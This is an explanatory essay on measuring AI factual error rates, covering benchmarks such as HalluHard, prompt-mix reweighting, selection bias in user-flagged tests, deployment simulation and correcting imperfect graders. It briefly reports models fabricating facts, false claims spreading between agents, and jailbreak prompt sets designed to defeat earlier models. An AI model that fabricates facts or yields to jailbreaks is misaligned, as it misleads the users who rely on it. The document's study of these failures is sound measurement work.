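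A panel that gives the date as 2011 fails, then passes once the date is corrected to 2009. An accurate panel that is too long for the wall fails for a reason other than factual error. The tester should correct all the false claims together, because if two of them could each make the task fail, correcting only one would leave it failing and make that claim look harmless. The tester should also repeat the later steps several times, with and without the corrections, because models vary from run to run and a single success might be luck.

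Task scores can improve while the share of faulty claims in the reasoning rises. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared single models with groups of three or more copies of the same model that discussed or reviewed one another's answers. The study scored both the final answers and the claims in the written reasoning. The groups got better task scores in 23 of 36 comparisons. The share of faulty claims changed clearly in only 12 comparisons, rising in eight and falling in four. All four decreases came from one model, GPT-5.4-mini.

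Across models, better task scores went with fewer faulty claims. A claim-level rate may therefore be a fair guide for choosing between very different models, but a poor one for judging whether a new way of using the same model makes its results more reliable. Jang and colleagues also point out that a doctor acts on the stated reasoning as well as the conclusion. For that doctor, the reasoning is part of the result, so a false claim in it can make the task a failure even if the final answer is correct.

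### Several turns: HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models over three turns, each made up of a question and the model's response. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a language model playing the user asks two follow-up questions after each. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. In the first three subjects, a claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source is wrong or doesn't support it. In programming, a whole response counts as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

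| Model | Legal (claims) | Research (claims) | Medical (claims) | Programming (responses) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |

These scores date from February 2026, and both companies have released stronger models since. The last column averages three claim-level rates and one response-level rate, so it has no single denominator. No column gives the share of conversations with an error, although the test consists of conversations. With 30% of claims failing, that share would be close to 100% for nearly any model, which is a good reason not to report it.

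The scores also measure whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search got the reference wrong for 7% of claims, but for 29.5% the cited source did not support the content. Some of the unsupported claims are presumably true. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, which made it hard to check details in papers.

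In the subjects that required citations, the rate rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and report that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. This is direct evidence of copying, but there may be other causes. For example, follow-up questions may be harder because they ask for more detail. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation because users typically began with a broad request, then narrowed it to fixing one function. A single response-level rate applied to all 20 responses of a conversation would hide both trends.

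### Errors that spread and errors that models fix

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a long task, so that only the execution could go wrong. Models became more likely to make mistakes when the conversation already contained their own errors. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering were less prone.

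False claims can also spread from one model to another. Jamshidi had six AI agents answer 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading one another's answers between rounds. Jamshidi measured the spread with the reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the average number of people each infected person infects. Without safeguards the number was 1.08, just above the threshold of 1 at which false claims keep spreading. Safeguards that included checking claims against outside sources and isolating unreliable agents reduced it to 0.81, and reduced the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. When a few agents had most of the connections, the reproduction number was 1.21 without safeguards and 0.92 with them.

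Models can often correct errors that someone points out. When Jang and colleagues showed four models the flagged errors in their own reasoning, three made fewer errors on the second attempt. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. But someone has to find the errors first, which is hard for a user who asked because they didn't know the answer.

### How far the research on long tasks applies

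If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing falls to about 50% after 69 steps. At 99.5% per step, it takes 138 steps to fall that far. Sinha and colleagues use such arithmetic to argue that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a similar idea to software tasks, measuring their length by how long a person needs to do them. If an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each further minute of that length, its success rate has a half-life, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Under the same assumption, the longest tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. In the data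 Ord used, from Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the ratio was only a sixth to a quarter.

The fit was therefore imperfect, and later analyses suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Ord changed position in 2026, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life." *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether the risk falls, because differences between tasks can look like a change in risk within each task. Researchers can distinguish the two by running the same tasks repeatedly.

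The objection matters for factual errors too. Suppose half of all conversations are about subjects on which 10% of responses contain an error, and the other half are about subjects on which none do. The overall rate is 5%. Among conversations with no error so far, the chance of an error in the next response falls from 5% at the first response to 1.2% at the twentieth, because a growing share of these conversations are about the error-free subjects. Within any one conversation, the chance stays the same. In this example, 44% of 20-response conversations contain an error, whereas treating every response as having an independent 5% chance of error gives 64%.

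Factual errors therefore accumulate by the same arithmetic, but the measured rates do not carry over to them. Sinha and colleagues deliberately supplied the knowledge, so the failures they measured did not come from a model having a fact wrong. A failed software task may contain no factual error. Software also gives feedback about mistakes, since a program that calls a missing function usually crashes, while a wall panel with the wrong date gives no sign of the error. Kwa and colleagues observed that newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes but still struggled in settings without clear feedback.

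### Asking the same question again

A 5% error rate could mean that a model always gets the same 5% of questions wrong, or that it gets every question wrong 5% of the time. Someone who asks one question once faces the same risk either way. If people ask each question 20 times, the first model will have given at least one wrong answer to 5% of the questions and the second, if its errors are independent, to 64%. The second model's errors are easier to catch because asking again will usually produce a different answer, while the first model will repeat its wrong answer, making it seem more certain.

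*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency with 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four similar ones. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries at every question in a family, the average fell to 86%. Much of that drop is expected because the chance of an error grows with the number of tries. Four independent tries at 97% each would all succeed only 89% of the time. Other models were far less consistent. One gave at least one correct answer in nearly every family but was consistently right in only 18.6% of them.

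The remaining 14% is not a factual error rate, because visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, in tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The exam shows how much a stricter unit can lower a score but provides little evidence about how consistently models recall facts.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored the responses to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases. In one, a model abandoned a coherent answer. Chatbots also presented outdated information as current, and gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Those errors seem more likely to recur than random slips, so a user who asked again the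 next day might well get the same wrong answer.

### Ten years of mammograms

In medical screening, a small risk of error per test can become a large one over a lifetime of testing. Elmore and colleagues (1998), in *Ten-Year Risk of False Positive Screening Mammograms and Clinical Breast Examinations*, followed 2,400 women over a decade. About 6.5% of their mammograms were false positives. Most of the women had only a few mammograms, and 24% had at least one false positive. The researchers estimated that 49% of women would have at least one after ten mammograms. Treating each mammogram as an independent 6.5% risk also gives 49%.

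Hubbard and colleagues (2011) studied a much larger group in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Recall or Biopsy Recommendation After 10 Years of Screening Mammography*. A healthy woman had a 16.3% chance of being called back for more tests after her first mammogram and a 9.6% chance after each later one. For women who started annual screening at 40, the chance of at least one such recall in ten years was 61%. If the ten scans were independent, it would be 66%, so false positives seem to have clustered somewhat in the same women. With screening every two years, the ten-year chance fell to 42%.

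Most of these false alarms ended with further tests, much as a user may correct a wrong answer before acting on it. Over the same ten years of annual screening, 7% of women received a mistaken recommendation for a biopsy. A woman deciding whether to start screening needs the ten-year figures, while a radiologist comparing two machines needs the rate per scan. The odds of a false alarm were about half as high when the radiologist had a previous mammogram for comparison. In HalluHard, by contrast, the earlier part of the conversation often seems to have led to more errors.

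### Medication errors per dose, per admission and per patient-day

Hospitals have several denominators for medication errors as well. Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Relationship Between Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, found 530 errors in 10,070 medication orders at one hospital:

| Denominator | Errors |
|---|---|
| Per 100 orders | 5.3 |
| Per admission | 1.4 |
| Per 1,000 patient-days | about 300 |

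A patient-day is one patient spending one day in the hospital. Errors per admission rise when patients stay longer, even if the staff are no more careless, so the rate per patient-day is fairer for comparing hospitals with short stays to those with long ones. It still doesn't account for the number of drugs each patient takes. The rate per order does, but patients can't tell from it how many errors to expect during a stay. Only 5 of the 530 errors led to an injury.

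Counting errors per dose can give a different rate again. *Medication Errors Observed in 36 Health Care Facilities* (Barker and colleagues, 2002) found errors in 19% of 3,216 doses. Doses given at the wrong time made up 43% of those errors, and leaving them out would reduce the rate to about 11%.

The stage at which an error happens affects whether anyone catches it. In another study from 1995, *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events*, Bates and colleagues reported that hospital staff intercepted 48% of the serious errors doctors made when ordering drugs, but none of those nurses made when giving them. Early errors in a long AI task likewise leave more chances for correction, though they can also affect more of the later steps. A tester could record the step where each error appeared and the step, if any, where someone corrected it.

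### Errors per user and in total

AI models' errors can be reported per user-month, much as hospitals report adverse events per patient-day. The expected number of errors is the error rate multiplied by the amount of use. Unlike the chance of at least one error, it doesn't depend on whether errors are independent.

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues reported that in July 2025 about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. That is about 26 messages each, or 110 a month. If every message gets one response, OpenAI's two response-level rates for GPT-5 imply the following:

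| Model | Responses with a major error | Per user per month | All users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | 11.6% | 13 | 2.1 billion |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.8% | 5 | 860 million |

These are rough figures. The usage data come from just before the release of GPT-5, and the table pretends that one model handled everything.

A regulator can use totals to see how many responses a small change in the rate would affect. At this volume, a change of one percentage point would affect 180 million responses a week. Harm that results from only a small fraction of errors may also be common in absolute terms. If one major error in 100,000 led to an injury, the lower total would still mean about 8,600 injuries a week. Nobody has measured that proportion, and without it a regulator can't estimate harm from the total number of errors.

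Total error counts are a poor way to compare companies because they grow with popularity. If a developer halves its error rate while use triples, total errors rise by 50%, even though users are better off per question. A limit on total errors would penalize that developer more than a small competitor with a much worse model. Totals also don't show how many errors people would have encountered if they had used a search engine or asked a friend instead.

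A user learns almost nothing from a chatbot's total of two billion errors a week, since the same model with a tenth of the users would make 200 million and be no safer. Even the 13 per month is an average over people who use chatbots very differently. Someone who mostly asks for help wording emails may see hardly any factual errors, while someone who asks about obscure court cases may see dozens. An error rate for questions like their own would be more useful to both.

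## Which prompts were tested: carrying a rate from a benchmark to real use

A published error rate applies to a chatbot user's questions about obscure court cases only if the testers asked similar questions of the same model with the same settings. gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly and made a major error in 4.8% of its ChatGPT responses, but neither figure is its general error rate. An error rate depends on the model, its *configuration* (the version, tools, instructions and reasoning effort) and the *prompt mix* (the proportions of easy, hard and high-stakes prompts), much as a medical test's sensitivity depends partly on the patients in the study.

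### Three sets of difficult prompts

In 2026 OpenAI tested the models that handle everyday chats on three sets of prompts:

- *fact-heavy*: prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve a lot of factual content;
- *user-flagged*: conversations, with identifying details removed, that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors;
- *high-stakes*: difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

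In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI says it chose prompts on which the model is most likely to hallucinate, to get "a sensitive research signal over time". It warns that the results "do not reflect production prevalence" (how common errors are in actual use).

The warning applies even to the fact-heavy set, which represents only part of ChatGPT's traffic and leaves out, for example, most requests to reword an email. Suppose 30% of conversations are fact-heavy and 10% of the responses in them contain an error, compared with 1% in other conversations. The overall rate is then 3.7%, so a reader who took 10% as the general rate would overstate it almost threefold.

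The choice of prompt set also affects how two models compare. In its August update, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of two new models, had an error rate more than 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on high-stakes prompts, but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. For the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, the reduction was about 60% on all three. Both comparisons use GPT-5.5 Instant as the baseline, so Luna must err about as often as Sol on high-stakes prompts and roughly 75% more often on the others. Luna might therefore be a reasonable choice for a clinic, but a history teacher would have good reason to prefer Sol.

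### Reweighting by type of prompt

Which of two models has the lower error rate can depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose model A makes an error in 1% of its responses to easy prompts and 12% of its responses to hard ones, while model B's rates are 2% and 8%. Model A then has the lower overall rate only if fewer than 20% of the prompts are hard.

| Share of prompts that are hard | Model A | Model B |
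|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.55% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 12% | 8% |

A's error rate is 1 percentage point lower than B's on easy prompts and 4 points higher on hard ones. B therefore has the lower error rate on a test made up only of hard prompts, but A has the lower rate in everyday use if 5% of prompts are hard. They tie when 20% are hard, because there are then four easy prompts for every hard one.

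Each figure in the table is a weighted average:

overall error rate = (share of easy prompts × error rate on easy prompts) + (share of hard prompts × error rate on hard prompts)

With more types of prompt, the formula has more terms. Epidemiologists use the same method, called *direct standardization*, to compare death rates. A town full of retirees may have a higher death rate than a university town even if its residents are less likely to die at any given age. To compare the towns fairly, an epidemiologist multiplies each town's death rate in every age group by that group's share of one standard population, then adds up the results for each town. A hospital choosing between A and B can do the same with its own prompts as the standard population.

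The hospital needs a separate error rate for each type of prompt, and it has to know its own mix of types. Each type must also be narrow enough that its prompts are similarly difficult. If "hard" covers both a common drug interaction and a rare genetic disorder, and the hospital asks mostly about the disorder, reweighting will still give too low a rate. This is the spectrum effect again, because reweighting corrects for the share of hard prompts but not for how hard they are.

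The weights depend on the unit, too. A response-level rate needs each prompt type's share of responses, and a claim-level rate needs its share of claims. If 5% of prompts are hard, and the model makes 20 claims per hard prompt and 5 per easy one, hard prompts account for 17% of the claims.

OpenAI has used a much cruder conversion for another kind of failure. One of its tests measures harmful stereotyping in responses to users with typically male or female names, using prompts chosen to be ten times as difficult as normal traffic. To estimate bias in normal traffic, OpenAI divides the test result by 10, which gives GPT-5.5 Instant a score of 0.0101. Dividing every model's result by the same number can't change their order. For models A and B, it would turn 12% and 8% into 1.2% and 0.8%, so B would still look better. If 5% of prompts in real use are hard, the correct divisors are about 7.7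 for A and 3.5 for B, which makes A better.

### Testing on an older model's failures

A test built from an older model's recorded failures can make a new model look better even when it isn't. One reason is *regression to the mean*. Cases selected for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time, because luck contributed to the first result. For example, when doctors recruit patients on the basis of one high blood pressure reading, the average reading at the next visit is usually lower, even without treatment.

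Suppose a model responds to 10,000 prompts. Its chance of an error is 40% on 1,000 hard prompts and 1% on the other 9,000. It makes about 490 errors, and the tester saves those prompts as a new test. The model's recorded error rate on this test is 100%, because the test contains only prompts it got wrong. If the same model answers them again, it will make about 161 errors, or 33%. Its error rate appears to have fallen by two-thirds, although the model has not changed.

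Running the old model again gives a fair baseline for luck, and OpenAI seems to do this, since it takes comparison figures from the latest versions of its older models. But a rerun doesn't correct for each model having its own weak spots. Suppose an old model always gets the same 500 of 10,000 questions wrong, and a new model always gets 600 wrong, of which 200 are the same. The new model is slightly worse overall. The results depend on whose failures the tester uses:

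| Questions in the test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5% | 6% |
| The old model's 500 failures | 100% | 40% |
| The new model's 600 failures | 33% | 100% |
| The 900 that either model got wrong | 56% | 67% |

Combining both models' failures ranks the two models correctly and, in this simple case, also gives the right ratio between their rates. Testers can also use failures from an unrelated model, though a new model may share more weaknesses with one related model than with another.

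OpenAI relies heavily on user-flagged conversations to test factuality. They are the only factuality test in the GPT-6 Astra card and the only test listed under "Hallucinations" in two later OpenAI publications, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. For Astra, OpenAI reports how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user flagged. OpenAI says to expect much higher error rates on these conversations than in actual use.

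The repeated-error measure is more vulnerable to selection than the overall error measure, because each conversation was selected for a mistake an earlier model made, and the measure counts only repeats of that mistake. A new model that replaced each old mistake with a different one would score perfectly on repeated errors but show no improvement in the share of responses with any error. GPT-5.6 Sol showed some of this pattern, improving more on repeated errors than on errors overall.

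Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures. Some of that improvement could come from how the conversations were selected, depending on how many of the flagged ones were Sol's own. But Astra also gave about half as many wrong answers as Sol on AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis did not build from complaints about OpenAI's models, so most of the improvement is probably real.

OpenAI acknowledges a similar bias in its tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help. It expected GPT-5.5 and Sol to do worse than Astra on a fixed set of these prompts because attackers had designed them to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, to check whether Astra could also resist attacks unlike those in its training. The factuality test could use a similar precaution.

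Users also can't flag errors they don't notice. A reader may well flag a wrong capital city but accept a wrong date in a biography. A model could therefore improve on flagged conversations without improving on the less obvious errors, which are more likely to do harm because nobody corrects them.

### Estimating error rates in actual use

Before releasing a new model, a developer can estimate how often it will err in actual use by giving it real conversations from an older model. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each. An automated grader then labeled the responses. OpenAI used this method, which it now calls *deployment simulation*, mainly to look for unsafe content. For instance, it estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses might violate its harassment policy before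 any other safeguards took effect.

To check the method, OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 write new responses to its own old conversations. An unbiased method would give the same rates as the original traffic, apart from chance. The rates didn't always match, and OpenAI says the estimates sometimes have "significant biases", which it blames on changes over time in both the traffic and its own systems, and on the difficulty of recreating the circumstances of the original conversations. In earlier research, the method could still predict whether a rate was about to rise very sharply.

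The same card applies the method to deceptive behavior, including a category called "fabricated facts". The estimate suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 made slightly fewer errors on the user-flagged conversations. Both results can be right, because fabrication is only one kind of factual error and the conversations were different. However, OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details caused false alarms, and that these may have affected the two models differently. Perhaps the grader mistakes a model's correct use of a name or address for a fabrication when that detail has been removed from the user's message.

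If false alarms were equally common for both models, OpenAI could correct for them. Suppose GPT-5.4's true rate was 2% and its resampled rate was 3%. The false alarms would have added 1 percentage point, so a resampled rate of 2.4% for the new model would mean a true rate of about 1.4%. The correction fails if the bias differs between models, as OpenAI suspects it did.

Replacing only the final response creates another problem. The earlier responses came from the old model, and the user's questions were reactions to them. A new model might misstate a date in its first response and build on that mistake later, but this test would miss such errors. Conversations that involve web searches are even harder to recreate, because the search results may have changed. OpenAI had a similar problem with coding agents and built a simulator to stand in for their tools. When a model was asked to tell the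 original session from the simulated one, it picked the original 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A simulator that good might work for web searches too, but it would have to reproduce the claims that were online at the time, including the false ones.

### The same model with different settings

Web access is the best-documented setting. OpenAI's claim-level rates for gpt-5-thinking are 1.0% with web access and 3.7% without. If people asked for half of their biographies with web access and half without, and the two halves were equally difficult, the combined rate would be 2.35%. A user can therefore reweight by setting as well as by prompt type.

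However, web access does not lower error rates by a standard amount. In HalluHard, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate on research questions by almost two-thirds, but GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was slightly higher with it than without it.

Reasoning effort also matters. OpenAI says Astra's gains on flagged conversations were especially large at very low reasoning settings, so someone who always uses the highest setting should expect a smaller improvement. In the August update, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest settings, because the vast majority of usage happens there, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Each choice suits its purpose, but a reader who combined the results would wrongly expect the high setting's capability at the low setting's speed.

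Even a model's full name may not identify the version. After the August update, ChatGPT used the August version of "GPT-5.6 Sol", while Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, still used the July version under the same name. The 60% reduction in factual errors applies only to the August version.

### Voting questions and the developer interface

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, a test of voting information led to a public dispute about configuration. Gardner (2026) reported the results for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into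 missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

NPR reported the companies' responses in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Such an interface sends prompts directly to a model, often without the instructions, web search or safeguards that a company adds to its own app. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

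Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because an app might direct voters to an official website where the bare model would answer from memory. But if the nonprofit is right that errors are equally common with the safeguards on, missing safeguards can't explain them, and its reply largely answers the objection. A researcher could settle such a dispute by asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and having one grader score all the answers. The developer-interface rate is worth knowing in any case, since other companies build products on that interface and their customers may not have the safeguards either.

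The same argument arose in 2024 about Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, in which election officials and other experts rated answers from several models. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. The testers had used developer interfaces, and Meta called the findings meaningless because ordinary users would not access its model that way.

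The 2026 test took its questions word for word from Google's top autocomplete suggestions, which is a sensible way to find out what voters want to know, but people may give a chatbot more context than they type into a search box. The questions also covered candidates' backgrounds and policies, and across all of them 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error. By contrast, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers to its election questions. Forum AI tested four chatbots, including Grok, which the nonprofit did not test, and wrote about the results five months earlier. Differences in the questions and in the definition of an error probably also explain much of the gap.

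The 13.9% is an average over products, not over voters. If each product gave the same number of answers, the four products other than Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT were wrong or outdated about 7% of the time. If voters put 70% of their questions to ChatGPT, 5% each to Claude and Copilot, and 20% to the other four, about 11% of the answers they received would be wrong or outdated.

### Detecting change and describing risk

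The best argument for difficult prompts is that testers need far fewer of them to detect an improvement. Suppose a new model halves the error rate. If the old rate was 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 responses from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the old rate was 40%, about 80 responses from each are enough. This saves a lot of money for a developer comparing many versions of a model during training, who pays for every response and every check.

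Difficult prompts also cover situations that are rare but important. A random sample of 1,000 conversations might contain only a handful about drug doses, too few to reveal a serious problem with the model's answers about them.

However, a difficult set can't show how often users will encounter errors and, as the example of models A and B shows, it can't reliably identify which model will give them fewer. A representative sample can do both, at least for the average user. It is also harder to bias toward a particular model, because nobody selects the prompts based on how a model answered them.

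Testers can get most of the benefits of both by oversampling hard prompts and then reweighting the results. Suppose 5% of real prompts are hard and a tester can check 1,000 responses from model A. A random sample would contain about 50 hard prompts, and the 95% margin of error for A's 12% error rate on them would be about 9 percentage points. With 500 hard and 500 easy prompts, that margin shrinks to less than 3 points. The margin for the reweighted overall rate of 1.55% rises only slightly, from just under 0.8 points to just over.

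Reweighting only works if the tester knows what share of real prompts are hard. OpenAI can measure that from its own traffic, but outsiders have to rely on substitutes such as Google's autocomplete suggestions. If a developer published the share and error rate for each type of prompt, outsiders could do the reweighting without seeing private conversations.

The shares also need to stay fixed when someone compares models over time, because people may ask a better model harder questions. Suppose model B's successor makes a quarter fewer errors on both types of prompt, with rates of 1.5% and 6%, while the share of hard prompts rises from 10% to 24%. The overall error rate stays at 2.6%, whereas with the old mix it would have fallen to just under 2%.

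## When the grader makes mistakes

A grader raises the measured error rate when it flags true claims and lowers it when it accepts false ones. The size of the distortion depends on the grader's sensitivity (here, the share of false claims it flags), its specificity (the share of true claims it clears) and the share of claims that are false.

A sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% sound reassuring. A grader with those figures would do this with 10,000 claims:

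| True error rate | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Measured error rate | Flagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 5.85% | 15% |
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 6.7% | 27% |
| 20% | 1,800 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | 22% | 82% |
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 47.5% | 95% |

When 1% of claims are false, the grader reports an error rate of almost 6%, and 85% of the claims it flags as false are actually true. When the true rate is 20%, the measured rate is close to it and most flags are correct. False alarms and misses cancel out at a true rate of 33%, and above that the grader understates the error rate.

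With this grader, even a model that never errs would have a measured error rate of 5%, so progress becomes harder to see as the measured rate approaches 5%. If a developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls by only 13%, from 6.7% to 5.85%.

A very low measured rate rules out a grader this prone to false alarms. OpenAI's claim-level rate for gpt-5-thinking with web access was about 1%, so the grader can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of the true claims. Its specificity on those prompts was therefore roughly 99% or higher. The published rate doesn't limit the share of false claims the grader could have missed. If the grader caught only half of the false claims and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 2%.

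### Correcting the measured rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it. The measured rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

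measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first row of the table, this gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85 = 1%, which is the true error rate. The denominator, known as *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth.

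Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model graders. People first check a sample of responses by hand, called the *calibration set*, and the tester compares their verdicts with the grader's to estimate sensitivity and specificity. The grader then handles the rest alone. The calibration set can contain a larger share of errors than the real test, but the grader must be equally accurate on both, which is doubtful if the hand-checked claims are easier. (Lee and colleagues define the condition as "correct", so their sensitivity is called specificity here, and vice versa.)

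*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate a real grader's sensitivity and specificity. Human raters judged 28.0% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions wrong, while the grader marked 37.9% wrong. The grader flagged 27.1 of the 28.0 percentage points that people considered wrong, for a sensitivity of 96.8%. It also flagged 10.8 of the 72.0 points that people considered right, for a specificity of 85.0%. It sometimes flagged these answers because they lacked detail, even though they were consistent with the facts. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the grader would report an error rate of 16.6% for a model that was wrong 2% of the time.

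### What agreement with people leaves out

That grader agreed with the human raters on 88% of answers. Many studies report only this kind of agreement. If errors are rare, agreement can be high even when the grader catches none of them.

Two graders can also err in opposite directions. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), a human annotator and several models judged whether sources supported 102 claims. GPT-5.2 was strict, flagging 12 claims that the annotator considered supported. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient, accepting 14 claims that the annotator considered unsupported and flagging 6 that the annotator considered supported. Replacing one grader with the other would change a model's measured error rate even if the model stayed the same.

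Agreement is highest for short answers that the grader can compare with a reference answer. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) found near-perfect agreement between Gemini 2.5 Flash and two people on 400 such answers, and no sign that Gemini graded its own answers more leniently. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two language-model graders agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. This suggests that the choice between the two graders matters little, though both could make the same mistakes.

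Claims from longer texts are harder to grade. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with people on 76% of claims from English biographies, 86% from German ones and 83% from Hindi ones. The people agreed with each other on 88%, 89% and 100%, respectively.

People sometimes do no better than the grader. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labeled 200 claims and agreed on 73%. The small model GPT-5-nano agreed with each of them on about 77%, which the paper takes as support for using it as a grader. That is reasonable if the alternative is one student. But a tester who calibrates a grader against such labels will build the students' mistakes into the correction. If two people disagree on 27% of claims, the tester can hardly use their labels to tell whether a model's error rate is 2% or 4%.

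### When the correction fails

The correction is least reliable when the true rate is low, because a small error in the assumed specificity then has a large effect on the result. If the measured rate is 5.85%, assuming a specificity of 96% instead of 95% gives an estimated true rate of 2.2%. Assuming 94% gives a negative estimate, which testers usually replace with zero.

To estimate the grader's specificity to within 1 percentage point, people would have to check about 1,800 true claims. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of checking a claim from scratch at about $7.50, so this would cost roughly $13,500. For the same money, people could check 1,800 randomly chosen claims without using the grader. At a true error rate of 1%, their estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the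 corrected rate.

Lee and colleagues derive a formula for when the grader is worth using. Even if the grader in the example can assess an unlimited number of claims, the corrected rate is more precise than human checking alone only if the true rate is between about 8% and 87%. The method therefore helps least with the very low rates that developers prefer to announce.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* shows how a small calibration set makes a corrected rate of zero uncertain. In that 2026 study, GPT-5.4 sorted pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers into similar and not similar. It correctly classified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%. The correction therefore turned any measured rate below the 3.2% false-alarm rate into zero. But with only 94 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

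No correction can recover errors from a grader that never flags any. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent whose automated quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, though not all were factual errors. With a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%, the formula divides zero by zero. In a set of 220 conversations, the company's language-model judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to technical failures and a few fixed checks, so these notes had no effect.

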